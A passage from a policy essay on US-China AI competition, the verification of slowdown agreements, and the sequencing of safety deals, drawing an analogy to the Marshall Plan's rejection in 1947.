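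Fear can also push each side to go faster. If one country slows down alone, the other may take the lead, as josefely (2026) explains in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an introductory overview of ways to check an agreement. Each government may also believe that it can control its own AI systems and that the real danger comes from its rival's. It would then want more information about its rival and no limits on itself.

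The two governments' agreements so far are weak evidence either way. In November 2024 they agreed that people, not AI, should make decisions about nuclear weapons, and two years later they extended this to major military operations. Neither government gives up much today by making these promises, and the published accounts describe no means of checking them. The agreements do suggest that two rivals can agree on a common danger while still in dispute over chips. An offer of AI benefits might therefore do better if it followed a safety agreement, once both sides had some practice in keeping their promises. Marshall had no such agreement to build on, because the talks on Germany had just failed.

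This order is a guess based on a single refusal, and other cases could suggest the opposite. The Soviet decision depended on Stalin's hold over Eastern Europe, on German reparations and on a quarrel already under way. China's leaders may care most about something that had no counterpart in 1947, such as Taiwan, which Xi raised with Trump at the same meeting as AI.
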